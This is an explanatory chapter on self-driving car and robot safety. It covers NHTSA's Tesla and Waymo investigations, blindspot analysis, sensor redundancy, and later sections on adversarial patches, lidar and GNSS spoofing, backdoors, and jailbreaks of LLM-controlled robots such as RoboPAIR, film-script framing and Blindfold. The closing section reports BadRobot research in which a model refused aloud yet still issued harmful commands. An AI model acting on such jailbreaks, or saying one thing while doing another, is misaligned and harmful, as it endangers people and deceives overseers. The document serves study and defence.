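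The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its investigation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026), which is the last step before it closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026). The analysis covers nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

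In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a new way of processing the cameras' raw signal eliminates the effect of glare. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

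In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asks which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all. It also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what the company understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents.

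Tesla had until 12 August to answer, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those about the individual crashes and the radar document. As of early December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

Nine crashes aren't enough to show how dangerous FSD is in fog or glare without a figure for the miles it drives in those conditions. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes. The evidence that the system's warnings are weak is stronger, because it comes from what the system did in each crash. NHTSA says the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene.

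### Where a blindspot ends and a planning error begins

Under the repair test, a blindspot caused the failure if supplying the missing fact would have made the machine act safely. In the Tempe crash, the result of that test changes during the last few seconds. Up to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had not recognized that a person was walking across the road. Uber's replay suggests that it would probably have braked with that information. But 1.2 seconds before impact, it had correctly located an object in the car's path and still delayed braking for a second. The designers had chosen that delay, and better perception would not have removed it.

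Prediction errors are hard to classify as either blindspots or planning errors, because no sensor can detect where a pedestrian will be in three seconds, and some systems use the same network to predict movement and plan the driving. One workable rule is to count errors about the present as blindspots and errors about the future as planning errors. Losing track of Herzberg's speed was then a blindspot, while assuming that a correctly tracked cyclist would never leave the lane would be a planning error.

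Planners can also allow for what the sensors can't register. The sensors can't detect a child behind a parked van, but they can detect the van, so the software can mark the space behind it as unknown. Suppose a child could step out 10 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 23 miles an hour or less. A planner that treats the hidden space as empty and passes the van at 30 miles an hour has made a planning error, at least on a street where its operators would expect a careful driver to slow down.

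A car travelling at 70 miles an hour needs 70 metres to stop, even if it starts braking immediately. If its software has estimated that fog prevents the cameras from detecting a vehicle more than 50 metres away, and the car keeps its speed, the fault is in the planning. If the software has no such estimate, the fog itself is part of the blindspot.

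## Finding and covering sensor blindspots

If a self-driving car's software doesn't estimate how far its cameras can detect objects, the car gives no warning when fog shortens that range. Its developers therefore have to find the blindspot without relying on the car's warnings, preferably before it carries passengers. ISO 21448, the standard for driving functions that rely on sensing, sets out a method for this.

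### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Developers who follow the standard sort driving scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | The car behaves safely | The car could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It stops at a red light | Low sun hides a cyclist, and engineers have a recording of it |
| Unknown | It would stop for a runaway pram, but nobody has checked | It would drive into a fallen shipping container, but nobody has checked |

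Engineers aim to shrink both unsafe areas on the right. For a known unsafe scenario, they find what triggers the failure, then change the sensors or software or keep the car out of those conditions, and test again. They search for unknown unsafe scenarios with structured reviews, simulations with random variations and long test drives. The standard allows some scenarios to remain in both areas, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable.

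Test drives find common problems quickly. If a dangerous scenario comes up once every million miles on average, a test fleet has a 63 percent chance of meeting it in a million miles and a 95 percent chance in 3 million. Rare problems are harder because there can be many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 different unsafe scenarios, and each comes up once in 100 million miles. In a million miles the fleet will meet about ten, nearly always ten different ones. Fixing all ten removes 1 percent of the danger, and the next million miles will bring about ten more.

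### Guidewords for a hazard review

Molloy and McDermid propose a way of searching on paper. They adapt the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the chemical industry developed for analysing flows through pipework. Reviewers in a chemical plant take each flow and ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none. In a car, the flow is the information that perception passes to planning. The review goes roughly like this:

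1. Describe a driving scenario, including the type of road, the weather and what the car should achieve.
2. Choose one item of information the car needs, such as which area it can drive on.
3. Apply each guideword to that item and write down the resulting error.
4. Work out what the error could lead to on different types of road.
5. List the possible causes.
6. Write a safety requirement that makes the error less likely or limits its effects.

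These are some of the entries for a camera that keeps a car in the middle of its lane:

| Guideword | Error | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| As well as | The software marks an area beside the road as drivable too | The car drives on the hard shoulder, or in a town on a cycle lane or pavement |
| Less | The software detects fewer lane markings than there are | The car crosses into other lanes, possibly into oncoming traffic |
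| Reverse | The software reports a left-hand bend as a right-hand one | The car steers the wrong way |
| Intermittent | The software recognises the drivable area in some images but not others | The car drives erratically |

Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" to the traditional list. Their example is Uber's software in Tempe, which changed its label for Elaine Herzberg. Those changes mattered because the software also discarded her earlier positions. Reviewers therefore need to know what the later stages do with each piece of information.

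Some entries lead to protections that are easy to add. A forward-facing sensor can't correctly report a negative distance to the car in front, so the software should reject such a reading. Even a check this obvious is worth writing down. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that killed two people partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

The review gets long. For lane-keeping with one camera, six items of information, ten guidewords and three types of road make 180 possible entries, although many repeat each other. The review also doesn't give probabilities, and it depends on reviewers thinking of the right scenarios.

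### What a second sensor adds

Once engineers know what one sensor misses, they can add another to cover it. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same object one time in a million.

Now suppose 5 percent of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause that affects both at once. The shared cause makes both sensors miss 1 object in 20,000, since $0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.00005$. Unrelated misses that happen to coincide add less than 1 in a million. The pair therefore misses about 50 times as many objects as it would if the sensors failed independently.

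A third sensor with the same weakness would leave the figure at 1 in 20,000. Halving every sensor's misses would improve it to about 1 in 40,000. Reducing the shared portion of those misses from 5 percent to 1 percent would improve it more, to about 1 in 90,000. Engineers should therefore examine what their sensors have in common before adding more.

Weather is a shared cause of missed objects that is easy to overlook, because the sensors may seem independent whenever anyone tests them. Suppose 1 percent of driving is in fog. A camera misses 1 object in 10 in fog and practically none otherwise, which averages 1 in 1,000. If a lidar does the same, and the two are independent within the fog, both miss 1 object in 100 there, or 1 in 10,000 overall. A radar that misses 1 object in 1,000 in any weather has the same average as the lidar, but the camera and the radar both miss only 1 object in a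 million.

These figures apply to a car that responds if either sensor detects something, so it also responds to false alarms from either one. If the car waits for both sensors to agree, it will have fewer false alarms but will miss about 1 object in 500, which is more than it would miss with one sensor alone.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla's driving system relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar. Molloy and McDermid consider it difficult, if not impossible, for a car to interpret complex scenes with a single kind of sensor, and they see significant benefits in combining sensors that use different wavelengths. There is still a reasonable case for using cameras alone, because they are cheap and robust, and people designed roads for human eyes. Extra sensors also produce conflicting readings that the software has to resolve, and Molloy and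 McDermid list conflict between sensors among the causes of failure they have observed.

Fog, glare and darkness can impair several cameras at once. A Tesla's eight cameras have different viewpoints, so a low sun may dazzle only some of them, but fog affects all eight. The person supervising the car also relies on visible light, so fog can impair the supervisor and the cameras at the same time.

A camera-only car could be safe in fog if it slowed down enough. To choose a safe speed, it has to measure how far its cameras can detect an obstacle, and NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns weaknesses in recognising poor visibility. Several kinds of sensor seem the better choice for a driverless car, at least until a camera-only system has been shown to measure that distance reliably.

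Adding sensors doesn't help much when the software mishandles their data or misses what the data means. The lidar and radar on Uber's car detected Herzberg, but the software that processed data from both mishandled the detections. Waymo's cars have cameras, lidar and radar, and they still drove past stopped school buses.

### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Another approach is to have the software recognise when an object is unlike anything in its training data. The network in the last section was equally confident about an ordinary car and a shipping container, because its probabilities depended only on the gaps between its scores. A detector can use the size of the scores instead, for example by calculating

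$$S = \ln(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}).$$

The car, with scores of 8, 5 and 4, gets $S = 8.07$. The container, with 2, −1 and −2, gets 2.07. If the developers set the threshold at 5, the software flags the container as unfamiliar.

Developers usually run the detector on ordinary traffic and choose a threshold that flags, say, 1 percent of familiar objects. They can then estimate how many false alarms to expect in similar traffic, but not what proportion of unfamiliar objects the detector will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of everything a car might meet. For example, if the container's large metal panels raised its vehicle score to 9, the detector would treat it as familiar.

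Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a car passes 1,000 objects an hour and 1 in 100,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, so the car meets one about every 100 hours. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and flags 1 percent of everything else will give about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. The car's response to an alarm therefore has to be mild, such as leaving more room.

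Distribution shift can also raise the false-alarm rate. On the first snowy day, a detector trained only on summer traffic may flag half the objects on the road. These alarms are correct in a way, since the network's inputs do differ from its training data, but the planner can no longer use them to pick out the objects that need extra caution.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a stronger guarantee, about the true answer rather than about false alarms. Instead of a single answer, the software gives a range or a list of labels that contains the truth at least, say, 95 percent of the time. For the distance to an object, it works like this:

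1. Collect 99 objects whose true distances are known and that played no part in training.
2. Record how far off the software's estimate was for each one.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th. Suppose it is 1.8 metres.
4. For each new object, report the estimated distance plus or minus 1.8 metres.

The new object's error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 95 percent chance that it is no larger than the 95th error. This holds however bad the network is, but a worse network has larger errors and so gives wider ranges. A cautious planner can then subtract 1.8 metres from every distance before deciding when to brake.

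The 95 percent is an average over all objects. If nine objects in ten are vehicles and the rest are pedestrians, the ranges could be right for 97 percent of vehicles but only 77 percent of pedestrians and still average 95 percent. Developers can calibrate each group separately, provided the software labels the groups correctly. Conformal prediction does not address the most basic kind of blindspot, because an object that the software never detects has no range.

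The guarantee also requires the new object to come from the same conditions as the 99. Suppose the developers collected those in clear weather, and fog doubles the typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the range of 1.8 metres contains the true distance only 67 percent of the time in fog, but the software still reports the same range and confidence. Developers can recalibrate on foggy data, but they need the true distances for that data, and they need to know when there is fog.

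### Driving to the sightline

A driver can also limit speed so that the car is able to stop within the stretch of road ahead that is visibly clear. The car then doesn't have to detect what lies beyond that stretch, whether that is a stopped lorry in fog or a fallen tree round a bend. If $d$ is the clear distance, $a$ the braking rate and $t$ the reaction time, the car must satisfy

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t\right).$$

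With 15 metres of clear view, braking of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the maximum speed is 11.7 m/s, or about 42 km/h (26 mph).

| Change | Speed limit |
|---|---|
| None | 42 km/h |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 31 km/h |
| Slippery road that halves the braking | 31 km/h |
| 30 metres of clear view | 62 km/h |
| Another car approaching in the same narrow lane, so only half the view is usable | 28 km/h |

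The rule depends on an accurate estimate of $d$. Software that mistakes fog for an empty road will calculate too high a limit and break the rule, even though its arithmetic is correct.

People stepping out from behind parked cars are a harder case, because the clear distance may be only a few metres. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, according to NHTSA. NTSB found that the car had been travelling at 17 miles an hour and braked before the collision. The child reported minor injuries. With the braking and reaction time used above, a car needs 7 metres to stop from that speed. To stop within 3 metres, it would have to be travelling at 10 miles an hour. Companies have to decide where they will accept driving that slowly, and the case for it is strong outside a school at drop-off time.

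### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's record over the past fifteen months is an example of finding and fixing blindspots in practice. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the regulator, NHTSA, describes the cause. A long-standing feature was meant to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to make room. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software had misjudged what the driver intended to do.

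Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company updated all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritised waiting for the bus over keeping out of its way. In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems and reported 12 citations and no collisions.

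Austin's school district had counted more incidents, listing 19 in a letter that asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about the letter. Five of the 19 incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road. Waymo replied that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

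NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car.

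The car correctly decided to stop, but it then asked a remote worker, who overruled that decision. The November update had dealt with a different reason for moving off. Remote staff are a kind of redundant sensor, and a safer rule would let them tell a car to keep waiting for a bus but require further evidence before they could tell it to go.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that Waymo says it has had no citations since March and that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

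The fact that most incidents came after the update is weaker evidence than it sounds, because that period was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 21 in the nine school months after it, most would have come afterwards, even though the monthly rate would have fallen by 77 percent. The later incidents show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but without the totals, outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

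### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and operations dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. The filing gives two possible reasons. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, which would be a blindspot, or it may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, which would be a planning error.

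Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 driving systems in June. Its update addressed both reasons and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in a construction zone. Every car had the update by 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). A Waymo car also tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

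California's freeway ban followed on 11 November and covers both Waymo's commercial and testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes. It has no permanent remedy yet, and Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from those incidents. The other concerns people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this on 6 November. The failure resembles the one in Tempe if the software stopped acting on the officer's signal once it could no longer detect the officer. A human driver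 would assume the officer was still there and still meant "stop".

Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for the November recalls. The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number in the June filing, which the report may have repeated.

### Patching the software or narrowing the domain

Waymo updated its entire fleet in under two weeks both times, far faster than a conventional carmaker could bring thousands of cars into a workshop. But the diagnosis behind a fast update may be incomplete, because the same outcome can have several causes and engineers may fix only the one they found. An update can also create a blindspot, as the August 2025 release did when it changed predictions that an older feature relied on. Developers therefore need to turn every past failure into a test and run all the tests on each new release.

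They also need evidence from outside the car. Cameras on the stop arms of Austin's school buses recorded incidents whether or not the passing car had registered a problem.

Narrowing the operational design domain can prevent a failure even when its cause is unknown. A car that never uses freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. But the same trips then take longer and use streets with more pedestrians and junctions, so the total risk may not fall as much as the company hopes. The scenario is still unsafe in ISO 21448's terms, and the danger returns if the company widens the domain again before fixing the cause. Waymo's cars went back to freeways in the summer, and by October they were entering closed lanes again.

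How well a restriction works also depends on whether the car or its operator can tell where it applies. Freeways are easy to identify because they are on the map, but flooded roads are harder. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a fast road and slow down but not stop. NHTSA says Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. How well the weather limits work depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

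School runs are nearly as easy to mark out as freeways because they happen at published times. Waymo could have complied with Austin's request until it had shown that the update worked. The car that passed the bus in January did so at 7:55 on a Monday morning, while students were boarding.

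## Adversarial vulnerability: attacks on sensors, models and instructions

An adversarial vulnerability is a weakness that an opponent can deliberately exploit. For example, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses only when traffic happened to create the wrong conditions. Someone who wanted a car to pass a bus could look for those conditions and recreate them repeatedly.

Ordinary testing measures a system's average failure rate, which does not limit how often an attacker can make it fail. Suppose a household robot dangerously misinterprets 1 instruction in 10,000. A family that gives it 20 instructions a day will see this happen about once every 16 months. An attacker who tries 100,000 instructions on a copy of the robot's software will find about ten that cause the failure, and can then reuse them at will.

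An attacker's chances also depend on their access to the system, which *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes with three common terms. A *white-box* attacker has the complete model, including its internal weights. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, such as which language model a robot runs. A *black-box* attacker can only use the machine as a customer or passer-by would. Such attackers often prepare an attack on a similar public model and hope it also works on the target.

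### Why tiny changes can flip a model

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition network give the wrong answer. Engineers call these inputs *adversarial examples*. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that is simplest for a linear classifier.

Suppose a classifier decides whether a picture of 10,000 pixels shows a stop sign. It multiplies each pixel's brightness $x_i$, between 0 and 1, by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign". If someone changes each pixel by $\delta_i$, the score changes by

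$$\Delta s = \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i.$$

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which is less than three steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each of the 10,000 changes lowers the score, so if the weights have an average size of 0.1, the score falls by $10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 10$. A picture that scored 5 now scores −5, and the probability of a stop sign, which a standard formula computes from the score, falls from 99.3 percent to 0.7 percent.

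Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because the changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1, the typical total change is $0.01 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$, a hundred times smaller than the attacker's. A classifier can therefore pass any number of tests on noisy pictures and still be easy to attack. The gap widens as the number of pixels grows, and with a million pixels the attacker's change is a thousand times larger than the typical random one.

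Neural networks are not linear, but for changes this small they often behave almost as if they were.

Outdoors, an attacker can't adjust every pixel a camera records, but can put up a printed patch. A patch that covers 4 percent of the picture and changes each of its 400 pixels by 0.5 can move the score by $400 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 20$, twice as much as the invisible change. People can see the patch but may take it for a sticker or a poster. It also has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, which is much harder than altering a stored image.

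### Altered road signs and the cars people buy

By 2018, researchers had shown that stickers could hide stop signs from research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars people can buy. They reproduced three published attacks, using public models to prepare the stickers, and drove four cars from popular brands, all from model year 2023 or 2024, past the altered signs at 5 miles an hour.

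The researchers tested 30 combinations of attack, public model, sign and car three times each. In 28 of them, the car always recognised the sign. In the other two, both involving the same model of car, the stickers hid a stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

One likely reason is that three of the four cars keep signs in memory after detecting them. When the researchers showed one of these cars a sign for a second and then hid it for a minute, the car still registered the sign as it drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 percent chance at each, it succeeds only 35 percent of the time. A fake sign has to be detected only once, so a 10 percent chance at each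 of ten moments gives it a 65 percent chance overall. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the low success rate they found may not apply to fake signs.

However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop signs had memory.

Fooling one component may also have no effect on how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70 percent of objects but could still fail against a complete system with tracking, planning and control. But it also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface made a lane-keeping system steer out of its lane before a driver could react.

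Newer planners that learn to drive directly from camera images have similar weaknesses. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a printed-style patch made one planner leave too little time to avoid a collision in 22.8 percent of cases, up from 4.9 percent. The patch never made the planner leave the road or drive the wrong way. The tests used a benchmark built from driving logs, so no real car was at risk and other drivers could not react.

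### Patches that disrupt robot arms

A patch in view of a robot's camera can immediately affect the movements a vision-language-action model produces. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested an 18-centimetre printed patch beside a real arm. The arm's success rate fell from 72 to 12 percent at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58 to 8 percent at moving a toy between bowls. Each figure comes from 50 trials. Designing the patch required partial access to the model, including a measure of which parts of the image the model linked to the words of the instruction. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), another real arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one.

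Some of this drop may come from having a strange object in view. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that, on a set of standard tasks, the robot failed 23.5 percent of the time with no patch and 39.5 percent with an ordinary one. With patches optimised to mislead it, but made without access to the model, it failed 79 to 86 percent of the time. Optimising the patch therefore raised the failure rate by roughly 40 to 47 percentage points over an ordinary patch.

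The same researchers also controlled a real robot arm that was putting bread into a basket. When they placed the printed patch in view, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This control over the arm's position is more worrying than a high failure rate, because an arm that drops the bread fails at its task without necessarily endangering anyone.

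Removing a patch does not always undo its effect. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) points out that a wrong movement changes the scene the robot has to work from next. On one set of long simulated tasks, the robot recovered in only 7.7 percent of runs after the patch was removed. A brief attack can start the kind of drift that affects robots trained by behaviour cloning.

Patches are usually less effective on physical robots than in simulation. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) attributes this partly to the robots themselves, which smooth their movements and can absorb some bad commands. The patch in that study still made a real robot fail in every position the researchers tried, but they describe only a few trials.

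### False echoes and false positions

A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses, so it can register a pulse from another laser as one of those echoes. A false pulse that arrives 100 billionths of a second before the real one makes an object appear 15 metres closer. Attackers can use false pulses to make the lidar detect objects that aren't there or miss real ones.

Early demonstrations of lidar spoofing took place at walking pace or in laboratories, with the attacker at most 15 metres away. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that could track a moving vehicle's lidar from 110 metres. With the vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, their attack hid objects at least 96 percent of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away. A car braking firmly from that speed needs about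 20 metres to stop, so if it first detected an obstacle at that distance, it would have no room left to react.

Some newer lidars mark their pulses with a pattern so they can reject pulses from other devices. The researchers developed a version of the attack that defeated this protection, but it required some knowledge of the lidar's timing.

They also staged a crash in which a research vehicle running Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, hit a mock car that the attack had hidden from it. According to the project's website, this test was run at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. The results at 60 km/h come from separate tests, and neither those tests nor the crash shows what would happen to a robotaxi that also has cameras and radar. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how a hidden object could lead to a collision. The attack has to continue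 while the car is close to the object, and the car's software has to give the lidar more weight than its other sensors.

An attacker may not need a laser to deceive a lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) did it with mirrors, although it tested only one family of lidars, at low speed and in dry weather. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), false echoes misled a moving robot about its own position. Such errors matter for cars because their wheels are typically less than a metre from the lane markings.

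Satellite positioning is easier to disrupt because the signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. An attacker can drown them out (*jamming*) or broadcast imitations (*spoofing*). A spoofed signal that shifts the calculated position by 20 centimetres a second looks like ordinary error at first, but after a minute the machine is 12 metres from where its software places it.

Interference with satellite positioning is common outside the laboratory. In the war in Ukraine, both sides routinely jam the signals that drones use to navigate. In spring 2024, after interference forced two of its planes to turn back, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for about a month while the airport introduced an approach procedure that worked without satellite signals. The pilots noticed the problem and returned safely, which a drone without a second way of finding its position could not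 have done. It is unclear whether anyone was targeting those planes. If not, the case resembles that of the drone that drifted into a building because someone was jamming a different drone.

### Poisoned training data and forged commands

Some attacks begin before the machine is in use. Li and colleagues describe *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a trained model misbehave. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 recordings used to train a robot show a particular sticker on a table while the arm opens its gripper. The robot may learn to drop what it is holding when it detects the sticker. If no test includes the sticker, the robot will pass as easily as one trained on clean data. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues cite studies that built such backdoors into the language models that plan a robot's actions. The triggers were apparently harmless commands or features of the surroundings.

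Attackers can also bypass sensing and planning. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) lists the main routes into a car's computers. Forged messages on the car's internal network can replace the control command $u_t$ and operate the brakes or steering directly, so even perfect sensing would not help. A malicious software update could reach every car in a fleet, and corrupted maps could send many of them the wrong way.

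Eslami and Yu analyse these routes on paper. The best-known practical demonstration was in 2015, when security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile connection while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Driverless cars also rely on computers to operate their brakes and steering.

### Persuading a robot to cause harm

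Robots that follow spoken instructions can be attacked with words. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. To jailbreak a robot, the attacker must also get the model to produce a plan that the robot can physically carry out.

Choi's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes RoboPAIR, an early program for jailbreaking these robots automatically. One language model keeps rewording a harmful request until the robot's model accepts it, while another checks that the robot could carry out the reworded request. In 2024, RoboPAIR succeeded every time against a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a driving simulator.

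Barez describes similar trials with colleagues in the US. The robots refused direct commands such as "hit that person" but complied when the researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for an explosive device. Barez does not report how often the method worked.

A filter can learn to recognise a fictional story. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Blindfold that uses no story or harmful language. It exploits the fact that a series of ordinary movements can have a harmful result, such as putting somebody's phone in an oven. A language model on the attacker's own computer breaks the harmful aim down into such movements and puts innocent steps around the most suspicious one. A separate checker then confirms that the robot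 could perform the whole series.

In a simulated home, with OpenAI's GPT-4o controlling the robot and a safety check in place, 27 percent of plainly worded harmful requests got past the defences. About a quarter of those had the intended effect, for an overall success rate of 7 percent. The Blindfold attack raised the overall rate to 72 percent. It got 93 percent of requests past the defences, compared with 60 percent without the innocent extra steps.

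On a real robot arm, Blindfold got 18 of 20 harmful requests past the defences, and the arm carried out 12. The arm's built-in limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles were active throughout. They couldn't prevent the harm because the movements were within the limits, just as a robot could hand a toddler a bottle of drain cleaner without exceeding them.

The researchers made the physical test easier by giving the robot the coordinates of the objects. They also used harmless substitutes, such as a toy that they told the model was a person. Using substitutes was a reasonable way to test the model's judgement safely, but it doesn't show whether the arm could have hit a person who moved away. GPT-4o and the other models in the study are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

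### Danger placed in the surroundings

An attacker may be able to make a robot cause harm without saying anything to it, just by rearranging objects before it starts work. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack. Suppose a robot has orders to clear a desk. Taking a box off the desk is normally harmless, but if someone has balanced a heavy object on the box, moving the box makes the object fall.

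The researchers built three versions of each scene:

- a safe layout, in which the robot's usual action does no harm;
- a trap, in which the same action has a dangerous result;
- a control, with the objects moved just as much but without the danger, such as the heavy object beside the box.

Five models that control robots caused the dangerous result in an average of 83 percent of the traps, but in no more than 1.4 percent of the controls. An unfamiliar layout alone therefore does not explain the failures. The robots always identified the right object, and more than four-fifths of their actions were the same in the safe layout and the trap. Two other models, designed to predict what will happen next, did no better. People who looked at a sample of 30 scenes identified the dangers with about 96 percent accuracy.

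The problem also appeared on physical robots. The researchers' safety module reduced the robots' rate of dangerous results by an average of 62 percentage points, so the average rate without it must have been at least 62%.

The researchers kept only layouts in which the usual action was dangerous, so the 83 percent does not estimate how often a robot would cause an accident in an ordinary home. A flatmate could create such a trap by accident, and the failure would then be a blindspot. An intruder could do plenty of damage without a robot, but a trap lets them be elsewhere when it happens.

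### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A robot's actions may not match its spoken answer. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues describe research on BadRobot, an early set of attacks, in which a model refused a harmful request aloud but still produced the commands to carry it out. Someone listening to the conversation would conclude that the safeguard had worked.

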